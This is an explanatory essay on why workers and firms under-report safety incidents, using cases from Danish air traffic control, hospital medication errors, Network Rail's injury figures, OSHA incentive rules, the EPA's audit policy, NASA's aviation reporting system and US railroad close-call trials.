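In 2000 the chairman of the Danish Air Traffic Controllers' Association explained on prime-time television that his members did not report incidents because they feared sanctions. They were particularly afraid when they were partly or fully responsible for a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The Danish parliament then passed a law on incident reporting, which took effect in August 2001.

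SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), based on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, describes the country's reporting law. Controllers, pilots and certified mechanics must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's name without authority is an offence, and journalists can't obtain the reports under freedom of information law.

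At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators may give management a reporter's name if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or signs that the person is no longer competent. Naviair can then retrain the controller, limit the positions she works or withdraw her certification, as long as the purpose is safety, not punishment.

| Protection | US railroad statute | US workplace rule | EU aviation regulation | Danish law of 2001 |
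|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment for reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity for the reported error | No | No | Yes, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk | Yes, within 72 hours and with exclusions |
| Secrecy of the name | Binds two federal departments but not the railroad | No | Limited access inside the firm; no names in national databases | Yes; disclosure is an offence |
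| Limits on use of the report | No | No | Safety purposes only, subject to national criminal law | No prosecution based on the report |

Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The two totals count different things. The earlier reports were apparently all of losses of separation, since the Network also gives 15 as that year's number of such losses. The new rules also required controllers to report runway incursions, departures from procedure and equipment failures. Reports of losses of separation alone roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

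Pilots had filed reports before 2001, but without protection from prosecution or the press. Denmark told an international conference in 2003 that pilots' reports had risen by more than 75% since the law took effect (ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, 2003). As with Colorado's hospital programme, most of the rise probably came from greater willingness to report.

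It is harder to say how much of that willingness came from immunity, because the law also made reporting compulsory, and Denmark's paper compares the new scheme with a "non-mandatory" one. Naviair also set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report from any computer, briefed them on the new law, and told each reporter what the investigation had found. Any of these changes could have increased reporting without immunity.

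The duty to report and the immunity also reinforced each other. If a pilot reports that a controller brought two aircraft too close together, the controller is protected only if she has reported it too, so a controller who knows that the pilot may report risks more by staying silent than by reporting. Immunity alone would not have had that effect, and a duty without immunity would have required her to incriminate herself.

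A Dutch case offers more direct evidence that fear of prosecution discourages reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 under tow across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that controllers' reports then fell by 50%, and that the head of the Dutch air traffic control provider said his organisation was "still suffering because of it". The 50% estimate comes from someone with an interest in fewer prosecutions, but nothing in the account suggests that the reporting rules changed at the same time, as they did in Denmark.

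Fear can also make the reports people do file less accurate. ICAO's *Introduction to Just Culture*, a training presentation, contrasts a controller who reports to help the organisation learn with one who expects the event to go to court. The second controller has to think about protecting herself, and will presumably word her report with that in mind.

### Better-led units with more recorded errors

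In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisational behaviour, joined a Harvard study of medication errors in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of her 1996 paper of that name, describes how she found more errors in units with better leadership and teamwork, when she had expected fewer.

The researchers chose eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained medical investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, interviewed staff and ranked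 the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Ratings of relationships within the unit had the same correlation with recorded errors. The independent researcher's ranking of the units by openness also matched the error rates closely, apart from one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes. A nurse from the most authoritarian unit recalled that after she harmed a patient, her manager's response left her feeling "on trial".

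Two results count against the possibility that better managers had more errors to record, perhaps because their units were busier or their patients sicker. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions, which sicker patients might be expected to suffer more often, showed no relationship with leadership. Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in chart reviews. If the main reason for the correlation were that more errors happened under good managers, the chart reviews should have shown a similar pattern.

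With only eight units, though, chance could easily produce a gap between 0.79 and 0.31. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study is good evidence that a high count can come from openness, but it gives no reason to think open units were safer.

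### Whether a written policy is enough

Edmondson's eight units belonged to only two hospitals, so several must have worked under the same hospital-wide policies. Yet the units differed significantly in how willing staff were to report and in whether they expected others to hold a mistake against them. A hospital's written policy is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference, and the immediate manager's behaviour may matter more.

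The European aviation rules allow a larger but less precise test. Annual reports to the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The European Commission's (2021) evaluation of the regulation compared the actual numbers with a forecast of what would have happened without it, based on earlier trends and air traffic growth. Reporting was well above the forecast. Reports also had about 10% more of the required fields filled in than they would have had without the regulation.

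But much of the protection the regulation required was not in place during those years. Eleven member states had not designated the body that was supposed to protect reporters, and only seven had any arrangement between aviation authorities and the courts about the use of reports. At an industry workshop in November 2019, only four of 31 participants said they knew of a protective body in their own country. Employees are unlikely to have been reassured by a body they had never heard of, so the rise in reports probably resulted more from the regulation's other changes, which extended the duty to report and required more firms to set up reporting systems.

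The Commission found signs that employers were writing the just-culture rules the regulation requires. It could not establish whether employers followed them, and some workshop participants described cases that seemed to contradict the rules directly. Neither the Commission nor Edmondson compared similar firms with and without a written policy, which would settle whether a policy has any effect by itself.

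### Repeat offenders and accountability

A controller with full immunity could make the same dangerous mistake every month and report it every time. Her employer would have a detailed record of the problem but could not discipline her for it. Passengers could reasonably object that a scheme meant for their safety was protecting someone who kept endangering them. Immunity also lets people who have done something seriously wrong escape punishment by reporting it promptly, and the public may never learn what happened because the details are secret by law.

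The usual exclusions solve part of this problem. Denmark's immunity does not cover sabotage, drunkenness, gross negligence or accidents, so a controller cannot use it after a collision. The controller who offends every month would lose her position anyway, because Naviair's investigators can tell management about anyone whose competence is in doubt. The EU regulation also lets authorities take any action that safety requires.

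This reply works only if employers keep safety measures separate from punishment. A controller who loses her certification loses her livelihood, whatever her employer intended, and she may consider that risk before she reports. Alaska Airlines' exclusion for repeated errors has the same drawback. Repeat offenders have less reason to report as their employer gets better at using their own reports to catch them.

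A better defence of immunity is that it often gives up very little. If nobody else saw the mistake, the employer would not have known about it, and so could not have punished it, without the report. The EU regulation follows this logic when it bars proceedings only over breaches that authorities learned of through a report. The defence is weaker where flight recorders, radar or computer logs would have revealed the mistake anyway.

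A law can also give an employee immunity without giving it to her employer, but the EU regulation comes close to giving it to both. Authorities may not use incident reports to attribute blame or liability, so an airline whose reports reveal years of skipped maintenance has some protection. The regulator can order repairs or ground the aircraft, but to penalise the airline for the neglect, it would generally need evidence from another source, such as an inspection.

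## Bonuses, targets and penalties

A worker can lose money by reporting an injury even if the law protects her from punishment. Suppose a factory pays each member of a ten-person team $100 if nobody on the team reports an injury all year. A worker who cuts her hand in December loses $100 by reporting it and costs her colleagues another $900. Her supervisor may have a target for the team's injury rate, and the firm may be bidding for work from a customer that asks about that rate. Leaving a cut out of the log costs less than redesigning a machine, and all of them gain from a low count whether it comes from fewer injuries or fewer reports.

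### Network Rail's missing injuries

Network Rail runs Britain's main railway infrastructure. Under the RIDDOR regulations, it and its contractors must report two main kinds of injury to workers. Major injuries are typically broken bones, amputations, dislocations or anything that needs more than 24 hours in hospital. Lost-time injuries are less serious but leave someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days in a row. The ratio of reported lost-time injuries to major ones fell from about three to one in 2005/06 to about one to one by the end of 2009/10. Lesser injuries normally outnumber serious ones, so in April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR) questioned the figures.

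The Unite union raised the matter with Network Rail's chairman, who agreed to an independent review by RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) drew on 81 interviews, 36 usable contacts through a confidential reporting line, company documents and five years of injury data. Some line managers deliberately withheld the information sheet about the reporting line from their staff, so the reviewers probably heard from fewer people than they might have.

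RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries, or 37% to 42% of the estimated true total, went unreported over the five years in the two divisions with the worst problem, Maintenance and Infrastructure Projects. It inferred this number by assuming that the work should produce between 2.7 and 3 lost-time injuries for every major injury, then subtracting the number reported. When Network Rail searched its own records, it found only 76 more lost-time injuries across the whole company. It said that many old records lacked the necessary detail and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved.

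The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio of lost-time to major injuries. Using the ratio from British construction, about two to one, would leave only 250 to 300 injuries missing. RSSB thought that construction firms under-reported too, so their ratio was probably too low. It also had better evidence from Network Rail, which explained the reporting rules to staff and contractors again in mid-2010. Over the next 24 weeks, 82 of 801 minor injuries met the test for a lost-time injury, compared with 32 of 835 in the same part of the previous year. The ratio of lost-time to major injuries rose to 2.7. The work is unlikely to have changed abruptly enough in danger to explain that, so a large shortfall in earlier years is plausible, though its exact size is uncertain.

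### Targets, contracts and fear

RSSB attributed the under-reporting to pressure and fear, which it traced to safety targets, league tables, contract terms and other management policies. It did not say how many missing injuries each policy explained. But about 80% of them were in Infrastructure Projects, where most of the injured worked for contractors, so Network Rail's contract terms probably mattered a great deal.

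Network Rail judged contractors partly by their accident frequency rate, the number of reportable accidents per 100,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as a sprained wrist, and a few accidents could change the rate a lot. Network Rail's national target for 2010/11 was 0.15, so a contractor working a million hours a year could report at most one accident and still meet it. In 2006 Network Rail suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of safety concerns that included its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed that Carillion had suffered partly because it reported honestly.

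Direct financial rewards for contractors were smaller. Four track-renewal companies shared a bonus pot of up to £1 million, depending on a scorecard in which the accident rate counted for 6%. RSSB calculated that a poor rate might cost a company up to £100,000 in a good year. Contractors worried more about losing future contracts. RSSB found that some had an unwritten policy of not reporting lost-time injuries, and that some injured workers were paid to return on light duties. The rate itself was also manipulated by moving hours from one project to another to make the denominator larger.

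Contractors passed the risk on to workers. By one estimate, people on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, did up to 80% of contractors' work. They feared nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. A report could also cost their colleagues pay, because a contractor might test everyone nearby for drugs and alcohol and stand them down unpaid for up to ten days while it waited for the results.

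Network Rail's own maintenance staff were under different pressures. From October 2007, the company ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table. In 2009/10, a unit lost 50 points for a reported lost-time injury and could win back up to 60 by investigating it well. But an average-sized unit, with 430 staff, lost another 4,300 points if the injury also made it lose its certificate for 365 days without a reportable accident. The lowest-scoring unit that year had 28,400 points. When Network Rail recalculated the table without injuries and certificates, the top and bottom units kept their places. The largest fall was nine places, from 29th to 38th, which would have put that unit in the bottom ten, whose managers had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance.

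Frontline workers told RSSB they paid little attention to the table and would not hide an injury because of it, but their managers did care about it. Section managers had to travel to London to see the director after a reportable accident. They saw this as a reprimand, although the meeting was apparently a group discussion about safety. Staff said some senior managers used to respond to an accident by first asking "How's the guy?" but now first asked how long he would be off work. Workers who reported injuries described losing overtime or getting worse shifts. Others feared that a report would mark them out for redundancy, or that time off after an accident would count towards dismissal under the attendance policy. Managers said they would make allowances for accidents, but many workers did not know that.

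The timing partly supports RSSB's explanation. Under-reporting was already widespread in Infrastructure Projects in 2005/06, soon after Network Rail began using accident rates to assess contractors. It became common in Maintenance only in 2008/09, after the league table began. But Network Rail was also repeatedly reorganising its workforce in those years, so the dates cannot show how much of the under-reporting was due to the table and how much to fear of job loss.

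### Bonuses, and how much was deliberate

RSSB found no formula linking anyone's bonus at Network Rail to the accident rate, and did not think the indirect links had contributed much to under-reporting. Many people had suspected directors' bonuses of encouraging it. According to SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011), Unite had criticised the company for paying seven directors bonuses that partly reflected its safety performance. The committee that set these bonuses considered safety, but mainly deaths. Including the missing lost-time injuries would have raised the company's severity-weighted injury measure for 2009/10 by only about 5.5%.

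This conclusion is convincing for the directors, but less so for the managers below them. Maintenance managers' league-table scores counted towards their performance ratings, which affected their bonuses. At one contractor, a single reportable accident cut the bonus by 10% to 15%. RSSB found no evidence that directors had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors believed that measures like better gloves and a ban on using Stanley knives to strip cables had reduced the accident rate, and nobody audited the figures that seemed to confirm this.

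RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. It acknowledged that its interviewees were not a statistical sample, and some of its own evidence suggests that error played a larger part than it concluded. Until the end of 2010, the company's accident form asked how many days a worker had lost but not whether someone back at work could do their normal duties. Anyone who returned early on light duties could therefore drop out of the count without any manager intending it. An audit for ORR also found that people had misinterpreted the classification rules. Reporting recovered soon after the company explained the rules again, before the company could have done much to reduce fear. But the regulator was asking questions at the time, which gave managers who had been hiding injuries good reason to stop.

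### How common incentive programs are, and what they do

Many American manufacturers had schemes like Network Rail's certificates and mugs for accident-free days. For a 2012 review, GAO surveyed a representative sample of manufacturing sites and estimated that 25% had a safety incentive program in 2010. GAO distinguished rate-based programs, which reward workers for having few reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. About 22% of sites had a rate-based program and 14% a behaviour-based one, so many of the sites with a program had both kinds. Rate-based programs were much more common at sites with at least 250 workers (45%) than at those with fewer than 50 (12%).

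Pressure from customers seems to encourage these programs in America too. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those that potential customers had asked for injury rates had a rate-based program, compared with 13% of the others. Company size may explain part of the difference, since larger manufacturers may be more likely both to be asked and to run incentive programs.

Research on whether rate-based programs suppress reports was limited. GAO found six studies of incentive programs published between 2001 and 2011, only two of which examined reporting. Neither found an effect, and only one covered rate-based programs. Its data came from asking nurses how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and nurses may not know about injuries their colleagues hid. Three other studies found that incentive programs reduced injury rates, but both safer work and hidden injuries would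 lower the recorded rate.

Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed thought rate-based programs could discourage reporting, especially if the injury was easy to hide, the reward was large or the whole team would lose it. This is plausible, and Network Rail's experience supports it, but GAO had no reliable estimate of how many reports the programs suppressed. Researchers rarely have access to the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries. The evidence was slightly better for drug and alcohol tests after an incident, which 56% of manufacturers required. The one study GAO found suggested that these tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries.

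BP's refinery in Texas City shows why a low injury rate can be a poor guide to safety even if workers report honestly. BP tied workers' bonuses there to low rates of injury and illness. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO did not show that the bonuses had caused that fear. But an injury rate made up mostly of cuts and strains is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, and a bonus based on it gives managers no reason to look for that risk.

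### OSHA's position in 2016 and 2018

OSHA opposed rate-based programs more strongly under David Michaels, who led it during the Obama administration. In 2011 it barred them at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. One regional office estimated that almost 20% of its participants were breaking the new policy. Bracewell's *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful* describes a March 2012 memo in which OSHA warned other employers that rewarding workers for having few injuries might violate its rules on retaliation and recordkeeping.

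In the preamble to its 2016 rule against retaliation for injury reports, OSHA counted it as retaliation to deny a worker a bonus because she had reported an injury, but allowed bonuses for following safety rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs and Post-Incident Drug* (2018), took the preamble to mean that incentive programs were generally suspect, partly because they create peer pressure.

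Under the Trump administration, OSHA changed its interpretation without changing the rule. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs and Post-Incident Drug Testing*, Stille (2018) told the agency's regional offices that the rule did not prohibit incentive programs. An employer would break the rule only if it acted to penalise someone for reporting an injury rather than for the legitimate purpose of promoting safety. Employers could withhold a prize after a reported injury if they took adequate precautions against discouraging reports. Stille's examples of such precautions were rewarding staff who identify hazards, training staff in their right to report, and measuring how willing they are to do so. Just telling staff to report might not be enough if they stood to lose a substantial reward.

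The memo replaced any earlier OSHA guidance that conflicted with it. Regional offices also had to consult headquarters before citing an employer over an incentive program, according to Littler's *About Face*. The memo makes enforcement harder, because an employer can nearly always say that its bonus was meant to promote safety. Still, the evidence GAO had found was too weak to justify treating every rate-based program as a way to suppress reports. Measuring willingness to report is the most useful of Stille's precautions because it could show whether a particular program was doing harm, while a training session could satisfy an inspector without showing this.

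### When it pays a firm to confess

Regulators can also change what a firm gains by keeping quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed the choice facing someone who has caused harm and knows it. Applied to a firm, the choice is between a gamble and a certain cost. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that the regulator will catch it and impose a fine of s. If it confesses, it pays a fine of r. Silence costs p × s on average, so a firm that cares only about its average costs will confess if

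r ≤ p × s

If a firm that hides an incident has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, hiding it costs the firm $100,000 on average. The firm will report the incident if the fine for a reported incident is no more than $100,000. If the chance of being caught rises to 40%, the firm will report even if the fine is as high as $400,000. A regulator that is more likely to catch firms hiding incidents can therefore impose larger fines on firms that report, without discouraging them from reporting.

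The discount need not make firms more careless. A firm with a 10% chance of being caught expects to pay about $100,000 for causing harm, whether it confesses or keeps quiet, so it has as much reason to take care as it would without the discount. The regulator saves the cost of detecting firms that confess, and those firms swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which benefits any firm that dislikes risk. A complete amnesty would also bring confessions, but a firm that expected to pay nothing would have less reason to prevent harm.

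A legal limit on fines also limits how much a firm will pay to confess a violation. Suppose the maximum is $35 million, as it was for each of Honda's two series of violations. A firm with a 10% chance of detection then faces an expected fine of $3.5 million if it stays silent, so it has no financial reason to confess if the fine for confessing is higher than that.

### What the simple model omits

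A fine is often only part of the cost of a report. Customers may leave, victims may sue and inspectors may visit more often, as GAO warned in its railroad audit. Suppose these other costs come to L and the firm pays them whenever the event becomes known, whether by confession or detection. The firm will then confess if

r + L ≤ p × (s + L)

The table shows the highest fine that a firm would accept for confessing, given a $1 million fine if the regulator catches it.

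| Chance of detection | No other costs | Other costs of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | None: the firm stays silent even if confession carries no fine |
| 40% | $400,000 | $100,000 |

If the chance of detection is 10%, staying silent costs the firm $150,000 on average, while confessing costs at least $500,000 before any fine. With these figures, even an amnesty would produce confessions only if the chance of detection were at least one in three. This matters for incident reports because a firm often has to file them even when it has broken no other rule. There may then be no fine for the incident, so the other costs largely determine whether staying silent is cheaper.

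Those costs can also give a firm a reason to report. If customers would forgive an accident but not a cover-up, the firm loses more when somebody else reveals the event. Cruise lost its driverless permits after California's regulator learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. A firm that expects such a reaction has more reason to report than the fine alone would give it.

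The model also assumes that whoever decides whether to report bears the consequences and knows what happened. At Network Rail, that person was often a section manager who faced a trip to London, while the company would have paid any fine. A larger fine would have influenced the manager only if the company changed how it treated him. A firm can also avoid having to decide by not looking for violations.

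### Firms that disclosed violations to the environmental regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a discount of this kind since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, it waives the punitive part of a fine for firms that find a violation through their own systematic checks, disclose it promptly and correct it. It can still recover any financial gain from the violation. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, since recent enforcement makes detection seem more likely and immunity reduces the punishment for confessing.

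*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined what happened after facilities disclosed violations. Regulators shifted their attention away from these facilities, which went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggested that the lighter scrutiny was justified. The simple model leaves out the effect of disclosure on later inspections. For these firms, disclosure apparently led to fewer inspections, which made that effect a reason to disclose rather than a deterrent.

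That benefit could also attract firms that want less scrutiny. A plant might disclose a late form but not a leak. Toffel and Short's results suggest this was not typical, but the facilities chose whether to disclose, and a well-managed plant may be more likely both to disclose and to improve. The studies also dealt with violations of environmental law and do not show what share of its incidents a disclosing firm reported.

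### Rewarding reports and repairs

A firm can reward safety work instead of low injury counts. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of the alternatives OSHA recommended, including T-shirts for members of safety committees, small rewards for safety suggestions and a party when everyone has completed their training. A worker doesn't lose any of these by reporting an injury. But they reward activity, which can increase without making anyone safer.

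Network Rail had this problem with the positive measures in its league table. Units earned a point for each hazard they removed, and one unit apparently counted every hypodermic needle at a single site as a separate hazard. Managers' safety tours contributed about 40% of the average unit's score in 2009/10. A manager could earn these points without finding anything wrong, though the tours may have been worthwhile. Paying for completed repairs has a similar weakness, because staff can fix ten loose handrails in the time it takes to redesign one dangerous junction.

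The number of reports can itself become a target. RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* reports that Gareth Llewellyn, who was trying to change Network Rail's safety culture, compared its 1,200 near-miss reports in 2011 with about 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell. The gap may well have reflected a reluctance to report, but the companies differ in size and work, and probably in what they count. A manager told to close the gap could do so by collecting trivial reports, which would leave safety staff less time for the serious ones.

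RSSB recommended that Network Rail stop using accident rates as targets and remove them from bonuses and personal objectives, but continue to monitor them. It also suggested watching the ratio of lost-time to major injuries for signs of missing data, but warned against treating three to one as a fixed standard. If managers had to hit that ratio, they could record a few major injuries as minor ones.

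One of the league table's measures was harder to game. When a train narrowly missed someone working on the track, the unit gained 100 points if its own staff reported it and lost 50 if only the driver did. Staff had a reason to report even an embarrassing event, because the driver might report it anyway. This method would not work for an injury that nobody else had noticed, such as a strained back.

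## Sending reports to an outside body

Network Rail's contractors under-reported injuries partly because workers who reported them risked never being hired again. A regulator can try to change how employers treat such workers, or it can let workers report to an outside body instead. NASA has received reports from American pilots since the 1970s, and four US railroads have tested a similar arrangement. American pilots can also report to a committee that includes their own airline, so the two approaches can be compared within one industry.

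### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The FAA started its own voluntary reporting program on 30 April 1975. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA decided that people would report more to a body that could not punish them, and it signed an agreement with NASA that August. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1976.

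Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. She describes the event to NASA on a web or paper form and gives her name and telephone number. According to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), NASA's analysts read every report within three days, and in early 2012 they typically took just over one day. An analyst may phone her if something is unclear. NASA then removes her name and other identifying details from the record and returns the strip of the form with her name on it.

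The analysts also look for other people's reports of the same event. The controller who gave the instruction may have written one, and the two accounts together may explain why the pilot misunderstood. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the people responsible for fixing it, but does not check whether they act on the alert. It sent 201 alerts in 2011, on matters such as taxiway markings and navigation points with similar-sounding names.

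Most reports never appear in full in the public database. Between 2008 and 2011, NASA published the narratives of an estimated 13% of them. Its analysts include every report in a few serious categories, such as near mid-air collisions, and use their own judgement to choose the rest. The director told Rosenkrans that the program had a flat budget and sometimes could not afford to select more.

The pilot keeps the returned strip as proof that she reported. If the FAA learns from radar that she climbed too high, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This promise applies only if she sent the report within ten days and the mistake was inadvertent. It does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. It also binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the mistake from another source can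 still discipline her.

### How an airline handles the same report

The pilot can also report through her airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), if it has one. Airlines began introducing these programs for pilots in 1996, hoping the pilots would disclose their errors and the reasons for them. Each program is based on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union.

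The report goes to an event review committee with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the regulator. The committee first decides whether to accept the report, and rejects any that involve intentional disregard for safety, crime, falsification, or the use of drugs or alcohol. It can then ask the pilot for more detail, look at the airline's own records and recommend a remedy, such as extra training for the pilot or a clearer checklist for everyone. The members must agree on the outcome, so the airline cannot outvote the union.

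The FAA takes no action against a pilot if her report is the only evidence of a violation (the FAA calls this a "sole-source" report). If there is other evidence, such as a radar record, the agency may send her a warning letter or a similar notice, but it does not fine her or suspend her licence. A pilot who refuses the committee's remedy can lose this protection.

| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
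| First recipient | NASA | The airline's program |
| Who can question the pilot | NASA, until it removes her name | The review committee |
| Who looks for a remedy | Whoever receives NASA's alert | The committee, with the airline |
| If the report is the only evidence | The FAA does not see who sent it | The FAA takes no action |
| If the FAA has other evidence | It waives the penalty, with conditions | It may send a warning or similar notice |
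| Whose reports the analysts can compare | The whole industry's | Mainly one airline's |

NASA's scheme is better at finding hazards that affect several airlines, but an airline's own scheme is better at fixing hazards within the company. An airline that learns that three of its pilots misread the same checklist can rewrite it within days, while NASA can only tell the airline about the problem. Adding the two schemes' totals would count some events twice, because pilots can report to both and many airlines send NASA copies of their ASAP reports.

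An airline's reporting program lasts only as long as the airline and the union agree on its terms. The pilots' program at Delta lapsed in 2006, and by the end of 2008 those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had lapsed too. The disputes were largely about whether managers could discipline pilots over events the pilots had reported. The FAA urged both sides to settle, and the large airlines later restarted their programs. While the programs were suspended, pilots could still send reports to NASA, because NASA's agreement is with the FAA and doesn't depend on relations between airlines and unions.

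### The controllers who preferred their employer's program

American air traffic controllers preferred reporting to their employer, the FAA, over reporting to an outside body, which suggests that fear of the employer was not their main obstacle to reporting. Until the late 2000s, NASA ran the only independent program that took reports directly from controllers. The FAA then introduced the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) under an agreement with the controllers' union. Like ASAP, it promises confidentiality and non-punitive treatment and sends reports to review committees.

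Controllers sent 8,474 reports through ATSAP in 2010, its first full year, and 7,826 in 2011. From 2001 to 2011 they sent NASA 8,077 reports directly, an average of about 730 a year, with a peak of 1,689 in 2006. ATSAP therefore drew about five times as many reports in 2010 as NASA had received directly in its peak year. A fivefold rise in mistakes is unlikely to explain the difference. NASA also receives copies of the ATSAP reports, and its officials, giving a subjective judgement, told Rosenkrans that they were more candid and detailed than controllers' earlier reports.

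ATSAP is only partly run by the firm, because a contractor, CSSI, receives the reports and passes them confidentially to the committees and to NASA. Controllers may have trusted the contractor more than they would have trusted a manager. But the committees belong to the FAA's air traffic organisation, and the program still drew far more reports than a recipient that had been independent for more than 30 years.

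Some controllers still reported directly to NASA, which received 56 such reports in 2011. The program's director did not know whether those controllers were unaware of ATSAP or had something they did not want to discuss through it.

### Why neither source gives a rate

ASRS and ASAP cannot show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to report and their reports are therefore not a random sample of events. The National Research Council concluded that the reports cannot be used to develop statistically valid measures of aviation safety.

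NASA tried to fill this gap with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a trial survey of flight crews. From 2001 to 2004, interviewers telephoned randomly selected pilots and asked how many hours they had recently flown and how often they had seen particular events. If 1,000 pilots had flown a total of 50,000 hours and remembered 25 bird strikes, for example, the rate would be five per 10,000 hours. Because the selection was random, pilots who would never have filed a report were as likely to be included as those who filed every week.

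Interviews can also miscount events. Pilots may forget an event or wrongly place it in the period the interviewer asks about, and two pilots from the same cockpit may both describe the same encounter with a bird. NASA ended the interviews without making them a permanent source of rates. It also refused at first to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because it thought that releasing them might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. An outside body can therefore be as reluctant as a firm to publish unwelcome data, even if it has no power to punish anyone.

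Even a reliable rate of minor events would not necessarily predict disasters. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that analysts look for earlier warnings, but the National Research Council noted that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of non-fatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. People can still learn things from individual reports that they can't learn from a rate. If an engine fails on take-off and the crew prevents an accident, their account of how they did it may help to train other crews.

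### Close calls on four railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began planning a version of NASA's scheme for railroads in 2003. Accidents caused by human error had not noticeably declined over the previous decade, and the accident database showed what happened but not why. Workers had strong reasons to keep quiet. Under a 1908 law, an injured railroad worker receives compensation only if the railroad was negligent, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other.

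The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) combines an outside body that receives reports with a review committee much like an airline's. Suppose an engineer drives through a switch set for the wrong track and reports it to the outside body, which may interview him. The outside body merges his report with any from his colleagues, removes the names and passes the account to a peer review team. The team, made up of union members, managers and an FRA inspector, looks for causes and recommends changes for the railroad to make.

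If the event qualifies, neither the railroad nor FRA punishes the employee who reported it. Federal rules require the railroad to withdraw an engineer's certificate for certain violations, so it could not promise this without a waiver from FRA. It took two years to work out a model agreement that unions, railroads and regulators could all accept. According to NASA, most current agreements require an employee to report within 48 hours or three business days to qualify.

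FRA tested the scheme at Union Pacific's yard and lines around North Platte, Nebraska, from 2007, and on Canadian Pacific's lines around Chicago from 2008. New Jersey Transit joined in 2009 and Amtrak in 2011. About 2,500 employees could report at Union Pacific and about 350 at Canadian Pacific. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistical agency, received the reports from the first three railroads, and NASA received Amtrak's.

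*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed each site for about five years, using interviews, staff surveys and the railroads' own safety data. The evaluation numbered the sites to conceal the railroads' identities.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible employees | Change in derailments | Comparison location | After the trial |
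|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 at first, later 0.87 | 41% fewer caused by human error | Yes | Left |
| 2 | 0.75 at first, later 0.45 | 30% fewer caused by wrongly set switches, in periods of high use | No | Stayed |
| 3 | 0.57 at first, later 0.80 | 20% fewer in yards, not statistically significant | No | Stayed |
| 4 | 3.10 | 32% fewer, compared with 40% fewer elsewhere on the railroad | Yes | Left |

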